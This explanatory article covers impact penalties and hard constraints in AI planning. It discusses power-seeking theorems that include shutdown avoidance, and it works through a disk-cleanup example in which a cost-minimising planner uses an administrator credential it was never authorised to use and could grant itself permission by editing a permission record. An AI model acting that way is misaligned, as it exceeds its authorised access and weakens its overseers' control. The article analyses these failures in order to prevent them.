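# Side-effect and impact penalties in planning objectives

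## Why a planner uses any capability that lowers its cost

An impact penalty is a term that a designer adds to an automated planner's objective so that a plan's cost includes the changes it makes to the world as well as the effort of the task. A planner searches over sequences of actions, predicts their results and picks the sequence with the lowest cost or the highest reward. Route finders, warehouse schedulers and some robots and software agents work this way. Research on impact penalties deals with side effects, which are changes that a plan causes but that are not part of the stated goal. The standard example is a robot that carries a box across a room, as its owner wanted, and knocks over a vase on the way.

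A planner's capabilities are the actions, permissions and tools it is able to use, whether or not anyone has allowed it to use them. An ordinary search for the lowest-cost plan includes all of them, and it does not distinguish tools the owner meant for the job from tools that are merely available unless the designer writes that difference into the problem.

### States, actions and the cheapest plan

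A state is a description of the world at one moment, such as which files exist and how full the disk is. An action turns one state into another and has a cost, measured in minutes, money or any other unit the designer picks. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that satisfies the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. There are far too many plans for a practical planner to list, but an exact search algorithm still returns one with the lowest cost of any plan.

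The standard model for planning when actions have uncertain results is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s) for each state. Costs enter as negative rewards. Because the same action can lead to different states, the planner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions.

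Most MDPs also discount the future. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward by that factor for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 is worth 34.9 if it arrives after ten steps and 47.8 if it arrives after seven. The value V\*(s) is the discounted total that the best policy can expect from state s, and the Q-value of an action is the total for taking that action first and acting optimally afterwards:

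Q\*(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′), with V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a.

In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value. If breaking a vase changes no reward now or later, the breakage does not affect the Q-value of the path through the vase.

Now give the planner one more action. Let P be the set of plans that reach the goal with the old actions, let P′ be the set after the addition, and let c(p) be the cost of plan p. The proof that the new action cannot raise the minimum cost takes two lines:

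1. Every old plan is still possible at its old cost, so P is a subset of P′.
2. The minimum over a set is never higher than the minimum over one of its subsets, so min c(p) over P′ ≤ min c(p) over P.

An optimal planner therefore uses a new capability whenever some plan with it costs less than the best plan without it, even by one cent. The same argument applies to an MDP, where the planner maximizes value instead of minimizing cost. Adding a capability leaves every old policy available, so the optimal value V\* cannot fall in any state.

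The proof assumes that the search is exact and that adding a capability does not change the costs of the old plans. A planner with little computing time can do worse with more actions, because it has more plans to search. People may also react to the mere existence of the new capability, which would change the costs of the old plans. Neither exception gives a designer much reason to expect the planner to leave an administrator's password alone just because the password was not meant for it.

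### What the objective leaves out

The added-action result explains why a planner picks up a useful tool, but not why it would do damage with it. The best-known argument for that comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). An objective for moving a box covers one small aspect of a large environment and assigns no value to the rest. An agent optimising that objective is therefore indifferent to the variables it omits, and may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in the task.

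The state can be split into a part x that the objective measures and a part y that it does not, so that the objective is f(x). Two plans that differ only in y get the same score. If one plan scores 100 and leaves a vase whole, and another scores 100.01 and breaks it, a correctly working planner chooses the second, even if the owner cares more about the vase than the extra 0.01.

Discounting constantly creates such small advantages. Turner and Multicore's *Impact Regularization* describes an agent that is rewarded for crossing a room and whose best policy is to sprint across, making a huge mess. With the numbers above, taking ten careful steps around the furniture is worth 34.9, while taking seven steps straight through it is worth 47.8.

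Penalizing the robot for breaking the vase leaves out other damage it might do, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and Amodei and colleagues note that listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. The designer wanted the robot to do the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", and nobody has a formula for those constraints. The researchers suggest a general penalty for change instead, because side effects are probably negative on average: people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and a disturbance will more often spoil the arrangement than improve it. Particular side effects can still be harmless or welcome, and the researchers treat side effects as a stand-in for what really matters, harm to other people's interests.

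Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put the idea into a formula. They divide the reward that a designer ought to write into a task part and an environment part. Designers are fairly good at the first, because the task is what they have been thinking about. The second has to cover everything else that could happen, and a charge for large changes serves as a coarse approximation to it:

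R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here R_spec is the reward the designer specified, b is the baseline state from which change is measured (for instance, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing), d is the deviation measure that turns the difference into a number, and λ is the penalty weight, which sets how much a unit of impact counts relative to the task. Lindner and colleagues restrict the term "side effect" to effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward. Under that definition, better search does not remove side effects and may well make them worse, since a stronger planner finds destructive plans that score well on the given reward and that a weaker one would have missed.

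Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace other side effects to gaps in the planner's model of the world. Their examples include self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' model did not include the fact that a bird moves if the car edges forward. Such gaps limit what any penalty can do, because a planner cannot penalize a plan for an effect it does not foresee, however large λ is.

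### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The added-action result applies to one objective at a time. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) find that keeping options open is optimal under most objectives. They assume a fully observable MDP with finitely many states and an agent that follows an optimal policy.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on, over a range of possible reward functions R:

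POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for being in s, which the agent cannot control, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

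In the theorems, "most" refers to a count over shuffled reward functions. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling which state gets which reward. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the first as favour the second. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds under two conditions. The futures open after the first action must contain a copy of the futures open after the second, once some pairs of states have swapped labels, and the agent must be able to reach those futures only through these two actions or their equivalents. The same swap turns every reward function that favours the smaller set of futures into one that favours the larger, so at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour the larger set.

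A second theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, the case γ = 1. If there are several states where such an agent could stay for ever, it tends not to end up in any particular one of them. Since modellers usually represent shutdown as a state without exits, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The paper's example is Pac-Man. If a ghost waits on the left, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states favour going right, although hardly any of them resemble the real score.

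The paper proves less than its title suggests. The action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment the authors construct, one action leads to power 3/4 and another to power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The theorem also implies that optimal policies tend not to smash the vase straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer reachable futures. The results bear most directly on an off switch or a permission that somebody may withdraw, where another person could close off the agent's options. The paper only conjectures that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, and the authors say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone.

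The main objection to applying all this to trained systems is that a count of shuffles is not a probability. Nobody builds an agent by drawing a reward function at random from an orbit, and Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the objection with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He would prefer robbery if the values he puts on the two outcomes were swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffles in which he prefers a harmful act, but it does not make him more dangerous.

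Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If a defender of the theorems accepts this, then adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. If the defender replies that a sensible agent would see Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, then the number of states no longer predicts much about what the agent will do.

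There is a further gap between the theorems and what training produces. In May 2023, Turner added a note at the head of his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", and that it gave an unrealistic picture of the role of reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward during training strengthens some of the computations inside a network, and that the resulting network need not pursue reward. In the follow-up to the theorems, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They show that similar tendencies arise in any decision procedure that is "retargetable", roughly one whose choices can be redirected towards other outcomes by changing its parameters. Their result addresses the objection about optimality but leaves open which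 goals a given course of training produces. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the idea of power as a convergent goal, and that the idea should predict behaviour better where agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

Much of this dispute does not apply to a planner that searches against a written cost function, because the function it minimises is known and there is no need to ask what most cost functions favour. The added-action result applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network actually minimises the cost in question, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments and recorded incidents with coding agents.

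### Three ways to free a disk

Suppose a maintenance planner has to free space on a shared server and finds three plans. The costs and impacts given here are invented. Plan A clears the planner's own caches, which is slow but disturbs little (cost 12, impact 1). Plan B deletes another team's snapshots, which are saved copies the team could use to restore its data (cost 3, impact 8). Plan C uses an administrator credential stored on the server to raise the disk quota (cost 2, impact 1). An action is authorised if the responsible person has given permission for it. Company rules allow the planner to delete any team's snapshots when space runs low, so A and B are both authorised. Plan C is not, because nobody has given the planner permission to use the credential.

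The planner minimises cost + λ × impact. If A and B are the only options and there is no penalty, the planner chooses B, which has a cost of 3 against A's 12. With the penalty, A's total is 12 + λ and B's is 3 + 8λ, so the planner chooses A when 7λ > 9, or λ > 9/7 (about 1.29). The penalty then works as intended, because the planner accepts nine more units of work to spare the other team seven units of impact.

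Then the planner discovers the credential.

| Plan | Cost | Impact | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 2 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear own caches | 12 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 22 |
| B: delete another team's snapshots | 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 19 | 83 |
| C: raise quota with stored credential | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

A and C have the same impact, so the penalty adds the same amount to both, and C's total cost stays ten units lower at every λ. Suppose the planner may also leave the disk full, at a cost of 40 and with no impact. It then chooses C until λ reaches 38 and does nothing above that, so no value of λ makes it clear its caches.

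The deviation measure should sometimes score the use of an administrator credential far higher than 1, particularly if the credential gives the planner further access afterwards. But if the planner changes one quota, which anyone can change back in a second, and keeps no further access, the impact is small even though the act is unauthorised. If the administrator had agreed beforehand, the same keystrokes would have left the server in the same state, and C would have been the best plan available. A measure that compares only the server's state with a baseline gives the same score whether or not the administrator agreed.

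A separate penalty μ for lack of authorisation can make the planner choose A again. C then costs 2 + λ + μ, so A beats it only if μ exceeds 10, the amount by which the credential reduces the cost (12 − 2). The impact penalty is still necessary, because with μ at 100 and λ at 1 the planner goes back to deleting snapshots, which costs 11, while A costs 13.

Risk is a separate property. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by severity, by reversibility, and by whether they are certain or only probable. The deletion in plan B is certain to happen, but its consequences are uncertain. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the other team needs a snapshot that week, with a loss of 5,000, and a one in a hundred chance that clearing the caches under plan A slows the company's website, with a loss of 500. Both plans have an expected loss of 5, so adding expected losses to the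 objective leaves their order unchanged, even though the worst case under B is ten times as bad. Accounting for that difference requires a term for the tail of the loss distribution, which neither λ nor μ provides.

A large enough saving can outweigh any of these penalties. With μ = 11, the planner does not use the credential today. If the caches have grown by next month and clearing them costs 20 before penalties, the totals will be 13 + λ for C and 20 + λ for clearing the caches, so the planner will use the credential again. A hard constraint is a condition that no plan may break. "Use no credential outside this list" removes C from the search, however much clearing the caches costs.

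The two most obvious mixed forms do not rule out the credential. Amodei and colleagues mention a fixed impact budget in place of a penalty; a budget of 5 rules out B but allows both A and C, so the planner takes C. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a ranked objective from their earlier work, in which the task comes first and the planner reduces side effects only within a set slack, the extra task cost it may accept. If A and B are the only options, a slack of 9 is enough to reach A. Adding C raises the required slack to 10, and even then A and C tie on impact. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this ordering unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it puts the task first.

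Hard constraints remove plans, so by the added-action result they can raise the minimum cost but never lower it. Here, banning the credential raises it by ten units. Hard constraints also protect only what the designer thought to name, which was the problem in the vase example. They can also rule out every plan. If the caches are too small to free enough space, and rules protect both the snapshots and the credential, the planner has to stop and report that it cannot do the job. A 1994 software agent already worked under a rule of this kind, which forbade it to disturb protected files.

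## A software agent forbidden to disturb protected files

The Internet Softbot was a software agent that carried out requests through a UNIX shell and the World Wide Web. Its user described a result, such as a colleague at another university having the budget memos, and its planner searched a library of commands for a sequence that would produce it. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) identifies this ability to plan as the softbot's greatest danger. The planner was sound, meaning that any plan it returned would reach the goal if its stated assumptions held. But one request may have many sound plans with different side effects. If told to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot might delete scientific papers' LaTeX source files that nobody had copied to tape.

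Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, propose two rules against this. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over any order the robot receives. The softbot was a working program, but Etzioni and Weld call the rules "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". Weld and Etzioni support the rules with definitions, an algorithm and an analysis of how much computation it requires, but no measured results.

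### Dont-disturb and restore

The first rule, dont-disturb, names a condition that no step of a plan may make false. To protect files that have no backup, the user writes:

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. Each file must be on tape or still exist, so the agent may delete a file that has a tape copy.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the world before the plan begins and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A substitution θ replaces the variables in a condition C with particular objects, such as f with paper.tex, and W ⊨ Cθ means that the resulting sentence follows from the description W. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

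if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

When a planner leaves the order of some actions open, the plan is safe only if every order it permits passes the test.

Because of the "if" clause, the constraint forbids only violations that the agent's own plan adds. Suppose the constraint protects a user named Gore from having his files read by other users, and one of those files is already readable when the agent starts. The agent must not expose any of his other files, but it does not have to make the readable one private. It may also delete temporary files that it created, because they did not exist at the start and so the condition was false for them.

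This clause also keeps any set of dont-disturb constraints consistent, because an agent that does nothing adds no violations. Ordinary rules of the form "keep C true" can conflict. One user could demand that a file stay private and another that it stay public, and no behaviour would satisfy both. Checking for such conflicts is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. Weld and Etzioni even allow dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", which they read as an order to leave every instance of P as it is, true or false. A set of dont-disturb constraints may still rule out every plan for the user's goal.

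Some jobs require a disturbance along the way. A construction robot cannot fill a pothole without bringing its equipment onto the road, but it should not leave the steamroller and an oil slick there afterwards. The second rule, restore, therefore looks only at the final state Wₙ. A plan for goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

With restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress old mail files to search them, as long as it compresses them again. The last part of the formula exempts the softbot if the goal contradicts the condition, as when the user asks for an uncompressed file.

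Dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, so the agent should refuse a request to free disk space if the only way to do it is to delete valuable files. The goal takes priority over restore, because Weld and Etzioni regard tidiness as a background preference that a direct order outranks. In practice, the agent violates restore in more cases than the formula allows. If every way of reaching a goal leaves a mess, the agent carries out the plan anyway, even when the goal doesn't contradict the restore condition.

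### The test and its four repairs

The planner works backwards from the goal. It picks an action that achieves part of the goal, then looks for other actions that meet the first one's preconditions. Before adding an action, it checks each of the action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint. The function violation(E, C) returns the conditions under which effect E would make constraint C false. If E makes P false and C is P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q, because C then depends on Q alone. If it returns False, no conflict is possible.

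Suppose the planner considers rm paper.tex, the UNIX command that deletes the file. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the function returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means the deletion breaks the constraint if the file has no tape copy. If the function returns anything other than False, the planner must choose one of four repairs.

1. Disavow. If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner adds the action as it is. This would cover a temporary file that the plan itself created. It does not cover paper.tex, which existed at the start.
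2. Confront. Some effects occur only under a condition S, and the planner may add the action if it also takes on the subgoal of making S false by the time the action runs. A command that empties a folder, for instance, deletes the paper only if the paper is in that folder, so the planner could move it out first. The rm command deletes its target unconditionally, which rules this repair out here.
3. Evade. The effect happens, but the planner makes sure that the circumstances returned by the function do not hold afterwards. For paper.tex this means copying the paper to tape before deleting it. The planner finds the necessary preparation by regression, that is, by working out what must be true before an action for something to be true after it.
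4. Refuse. The planner leaves the action out and backtracks to look for another way to supply what it needed.

For paper.tex, the softbot can only evade or refuse. If it can write the file to tape, the user gets the disk space and keeps the paper.

Each call to the function takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of elementary facts in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint after the planner converts it to a standard form. Three effects and a two-part constraint need about six comparisons. The repairs are also fast. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of S. Evading takes as long as the regression.

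The number of plans the search will go through is harder to predict. Refusals remove branches, which may speed up the search, but they may also force the planner to look much deeper for a safe plan, or keep it from ever halting. The test can also be too cautious when the planner has not yet decided which object an action will apply to. Plans remain safe, but the planner may miss a safe plan that exists. Weld and Etzioni believe fixing this would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

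### Cleaning up in two phases

For restore constraints, the planner works in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring the restore constraints. It then applies the violation function to the effects of the plan's actions and adds a clean-up goal for each protected condition that was true at the start and that the plan has made false. Clean-up actions can cause new violations, as when wiping a kitchen counter drops crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner checks them too. If it runs out of ways to achieve a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

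This procedure can miss a tidy plan even when one exists. Suppose two safe actions, Aₓ and Aᵧ, both achieve the goal. Aₓ converts an old document in place, and no command can convert it back, while Aᵧ converts a copy. Phase one does not consider tidiness, so it may pick Aₓ, and phase two then cannot undo the conversion. The planner could then return to phase one, but it might have to search every way of reaching the goal.

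Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated. They attribute this partly to environments that make cleaning up easy, since most software commands have an inverse and people have equipped their kitchens with dishwashers. They also conjecture that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals one after another, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. Where both conditions hold, cleaning up adds work only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals. The argument is plausible for compressed mail files, but it offers little reassurance about irreversible actions, where the choice made in phase one matters most.

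### Why constraints and not a utility function

Weld and Etzioni also considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks world states from better to worse. An objective with an impact penalty is one such function. Their main objection to utility functions is the computation required to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. A planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. Weld and Etzioni concede that their constraints can express less than utility functions, but they value how easily the constraints fit into existing planning algorithms.

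They reject other approaches on similar grounds. Requiring the agent to prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless would be intractable. Engineers could build safe reflexes into an agent that does not plan, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different notion of harm.

There is an advantage to refusal that has nothing to do with computing time. Unlike a planner with a finite penalty, one under dont-disturb copies the paper to tape or leaves it alone, however full the disk is, and nobody has to estimate what the paper is worth in units of disk space. The decision to give it up stays with the user. (The advantage is smaller if the planner searches for ever and never reports that it has failed.)

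Experience with a deployed system suggests that users want such guarantees even when a planner makes good trade-offs without them. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a team of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. The assistants rescheduled meetings and ordered meals, using an MDP to weigh the disruption of interrupting a user against the risk of deciding wrongly on their own. The researchers report that the MDP's choices were consistently sensible over many thousands of decisions. Some users still wanted to be certain that particular decisions would come to them, so the researchers added constraints that let users forbid or require an action.

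Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, present the theory as a direct reply to the call to arms. They define four types of constraint that forbid or require certain behaviour, modify the standard MDP algorithms to produce policies that obey these constraints, and prove the modified algorithms correct. An agent can therefore use costs and constraints together, choosing by cost among the options that the constraints allow.

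### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the planner's model. Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that it alone changes the world, and that its actions have fully predictable results. Each action description must also list every fact that the action changes. On UNIX systems, for example, moving a file to a name already in use normally destroys the existing file. If the description of the move command omits this effect, the violation function cannot test for it, and the planner may overwrite paper.tex without detecting a violation.

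*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses two such gaps. If the model has no vocabulary for a side effect, nobody can directly tell the planner to avoid it. If the model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, a plan can cause it even when avoiding it is part of the goal. An impact penalty fails in the same two cases, so these gaps are no reason to prefer one to a hard constraint. But they do mean that a hard constraint only guarantees that the plan never disturbs a protected file according to the model.

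The assumption of complete information did not fit even the softbot. Etzioni and Weld describe its knowledge of people on the internet as "radically incomplete" and count planning under incomplete information among its most distinctive features. Taken literally, dont-disturb protects only what the agent knows to be true at the start. If W₀ does not specify whether one of Gore's files is readable, it does not entail that the file is private, so the constraint does not stop the agent from exposing it.

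Somebody must also decide what to protect. One sentence with a variable can cover every file on the system, which keeps the list short. But protecting every fact in the model would forbid nearly all useful work, as Weld and Etzioni point out, so they ask how much harm the agent may do. They also suggest a rule for valuable resources, min-consume, but admit that obeying it may require the agent to examine every plan to find the one that consumes the least, which brings back the search they wanted to avoid.

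The backup rule doesn't stop the agent from using an administrator credential left on a server, since using the credential deletes no file. A designer could add dont-disturb( unused(k) ∨ permitted(k) ), which lets the agent use credential k only with permission. The evade repair then gives the planner the subgoal of making permitted(k) true. The planner might ask the administrator, but if the model contains an action that edits the permission record, that action also satisfies the subgoal. The rule works only if the planner has no way to grant itself permission.

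Weld and Etzioni list many of these weaknesses themselves. They ask whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm, how an agent could handle trade-offs without the heavy computation of decision theory, and how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Because Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction, they consider extending the constraints to other people's actions, so that the agent would stop a user from deleting her own files by mistake. They expect users would find this "extremely annoying". The agent would not know what other people were trying to do, and it might tidy up while they were still working.

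Later researchers have kept the idea of a condition that no plan may break. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study conditions that must stay false throughout a plan. A planner can simply discard every state in which such a condition holds, but it can then waste time in states from which the condition has become unavoidable. Their techniques learn to recognise these states during the search, and often did better than simple discarding in a large-scale experiment. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar standard to robots, under which a plan complies with the law if none of its actions violates the norms that follow from that law.

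In all of these methods, people supply the protected conditions or norms. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) note in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* that hand-built planning models often lack the symbols to represent many side effects. For models that have these symbols, they propose that the planner itself work out which changes to avoid by checking what other agents could still achieve after it finishes.

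## A classical planner that counts the goals it spoils for others

A robot that keeps the screwdriver after finishing its task stops anyone else who needs it from doing their own job. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues count a side effect as negative when it leaves other agents unable to do something they could do before. The softbot's user had to name the conditions to protect, whereas Klassen and colleagues' planner takes a list of things that other agents might want to do and looks for a plan that spoils as few of them as possible.

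They assume that agents take turns. One agent carries out its whole plan, and then another agent, or the same one again, acts. They compare this to roommates who share a kitchen and cook one at a time, each of whom should leave it usable for the next.

### Changed propositions, lost goals and broken policies

The planner works in STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems. A state is the set of propositions that are true at one moment, and any proposition outside the set is false. An action a has three lists: the propositions it requires, Pre(a), those it makes true, Add(a), and those it makes false, Del(a). If Pre(a) ⊆ s, the action turns state s into

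s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

For instance, moving a truck from cell 3 to cell 4 requires the proposition that the truck is in cell 3, deletes it, and adds the proposition that the truck is in cell 4. If the truck leaks, the action also adds the proposition that there is oil in cell 4. A problem consists of the propositions F, the initial state I, the actions A and the goal G. A plan succeeds if every proposition in G is true at the end.

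Let s_π be the state after plan π. Klassen and colleagues define three kinds of side effect.

- A fluent side effect is a proposition whose truth value differs between I and s_π although the goal did not ask for the change. ("Fluent" is the planning term for a proposition that can change.)
- A goal side effect on agent i is a goal Ĝ that i could have reached from the initial state with its own actions and cannot reach from s_π.
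- A policy side effect is a goal that a particular policy ρ would have reached from the initial state and does not reach from s_π.

The fluent score simply counts the changed propositions, although a designer could give a broken vase more weight than a moved chair. For the other two, the designer supplies a list H and a weight w for each entry:

goal score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i) · [agent i cannot reach Ĝ from s_π], over all pairs ⟨Ĝ, i⟩ in H

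policy score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, ρ) · [policy ρ does not reach Ĝ from s_π], over all pairs ⟨Ĝ, ρ⟩ in H

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Like dont-disturb, these scores exclude anything that was already impossible at the start. If an agent can no longer reach a goal, every policy that used to reach it has failed too, but a policy can also fail when the agent can still reach the goal another way. Klassen and colleagues count broken policies separately because replanning takes effort for the other agent.

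All three scores use the initial state as the baseline. Amodei and colleagues called a penalty on distance from the initial state "very naive" because it would also make an agent resist natural changes and other people's actions. This objection carries little weight in classical planning, which assumes that only the planner's actions change the world.

### The leaking truck

In the Canadian wildlife domain, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, so the list contains three goals, each with weight 1.

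The direct route to the factory cuts the animals off from the tree, the fountain and the wood, for a goal score of 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells. On a second route, it cleans some of the cells behind it, so the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain. Only the wood stays out of reach, so the goal score falls to 1. This route's policy score is 2 because the raccoon has to take a different path to the fountain than it had planned.

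### Turning lost goals into action costs

Klassen and colleagues did not write a new search algorithm. They rewrite the problem so that an existing cost-minimising planner solves it, and the cost of a plan for the rewritten problem equals its side-effect score. For lost goals, the rewritten problem works like this:

1. The truck uses its ordinary actions until it reaches the factory. These actions cost nothing.
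2. A special action, *clone*, becomes available once the truck's goal is true. It records the truth value of every proposition and ends the truck's turn.
3. A *reset* action restores the recorded state and gives the turn to one other agent, say the beaver.
4. The planner moves the beaver with the beaver's own actions. If the beaver reaches the tree, the planner may tick that goal off for free. It may also write the goal off at any point, at a cost of w.
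5. The planner repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has ticked off or written off every pair on the list, which is the goal of the rewritten problem.

With the direct route, the planner has to write off all three goals, for a penalty of 3. With the cleaning route, it walks the beaver to the tree, writes off the wood for a penalty of 1, and walks the raccoon to the fountain, for a total of 1. The truck should carry out the part of the lowest-penalty solution that comes before *clone*. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that this holds in general, provided each listed goal was reachable at the start.

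The fluent version needs no simulated animals. After the truck has finished, the planner must note whether each proposition changed, and each change adds a penalty of 1. The policy version uses regression, the backward calculation from the softbot's evade repair. For a stored plan of three steps, the planner works out the conditions under which the last three steps, the last two, the last one or none would still reach the goal. If any of these four conditions holds after the truck has finished, the policy still works. The planner only has to test conditions, whereas the goal version requires a search for a new path for each animal.

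Only the cost in step 4 stops the planner from giving up a goal that can still be reached, so the weights cannot be negative. A designer therefore cannot use them to keep a burglar's goal out of reach, and can only leave the burglar off the list.

Because the objective doesn't count the truck's own actions, the planner will accept any detour, however long, to save a goal with the smallest weight. This is like an impact penalty with an infinite λ, applied only to plans that complete the task. The task always comes first, so if every route to the factory ruined all three animal goals, the planner would still send the truck, whereas a planner under dont-disturb would not send it. On the full disk from the first section, a planner that counts spoiled goals would spare the other team's snapshots but, like the impact penalty, would not add a penalty for using the administrator's credential.

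### Results on twelve small problems

Klassen and colleagues tested the method on the wildlife problem and on adapted versions of three domains from the International Planning Competition: zenotravel, floortile and storage. They chose domains in which agents can get in each other's way. Each list held two to four goals or three to eight policies, all with weight 1. The planner LM-Cut solved most of the problems, but it could not handle the conditional effects in the goal version, so they used the planner LAMA for that version.

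| Problem | Ordinary plan: policies broken / goals lost | Plan with fewest changes: policies broken / goals lost | Fewest policies any plan breaks | Fewest goals any plan loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 1 |
| zenotravel-a | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 | 0 |
| floortile-a | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| floortile-c | 8 / 1 | 5 / 0 | 1 | 0 |
| storage-c | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 3 | 0 |

Counting changed propositions was a poor guide to harm. In the wildlife problem it cut the changes from 17 to 13 without saving any animal's goal, and in floortile-a it spoiled another agent's goal that the ordinary plan had left intact. Minimising broken policies did better. In the wildlife problem it found a route that breaks only one policy. If the two lists cover the same three goals, as they do in the worked example, that route also spoils only one goal, which is the minimum. The planner found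 it in 6.5 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for the goal version.

The twelve problems provide less evidence for the goal version than their number suggests. Ordinary planning lost a goal in only five of them, and three of those five are the same storage problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. In the other seven, the goal version had nothing to improve.

Ordinary planning took at most half a second. Excluding the two storage problems with extra objects, planning took 6 to 20 seconds to minimize changes, 5 to 10 seconds to minimize broken policies and 14 to 97 seconds to minimize lost goals. Rewriting the problem took up to 18 seconds more. Irrelevant objects made the process much slower, because the program creates a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. With three times as many objects in storage-c, rewriting time rose from 0.9 to about 50 seconds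 and planning time for minimizing lost goals rose from 16 to 54 seconds, while ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds.

Klassen and colleagues did not vary the number of goals within a single problem, so their results don't show how quickly running time grows as goals are added. The two floortile problems with two protected goals took about 55 seconds each and the one with four took 97, but in storage, problems with four took at most two seconds longer than those with two. Each extra pair still adds a planning task to the same search. Klassen and colleagues make the planner handle the pairs in a fixed order because it could otherwise try four pairs in 24 different orders.

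### Who writes the list

The researchers wrote the lists for these experiments by hand. The weights can be probabilities. If w(Ĝ, i) is the chance that agent i acts next and wants Ĝ, the goal score is the chance that the plan has spoiled the next agent's goal. For example, if the chances are 60% for the tree, 30% for the fountain and 10% for the wood, the cleaning route has a 10% chance of spoiling the next agent's goal. A designer who wants to protect people's freedom to choose can instead weight each goal by how much it matters, even if nobody is likely to pursue it.

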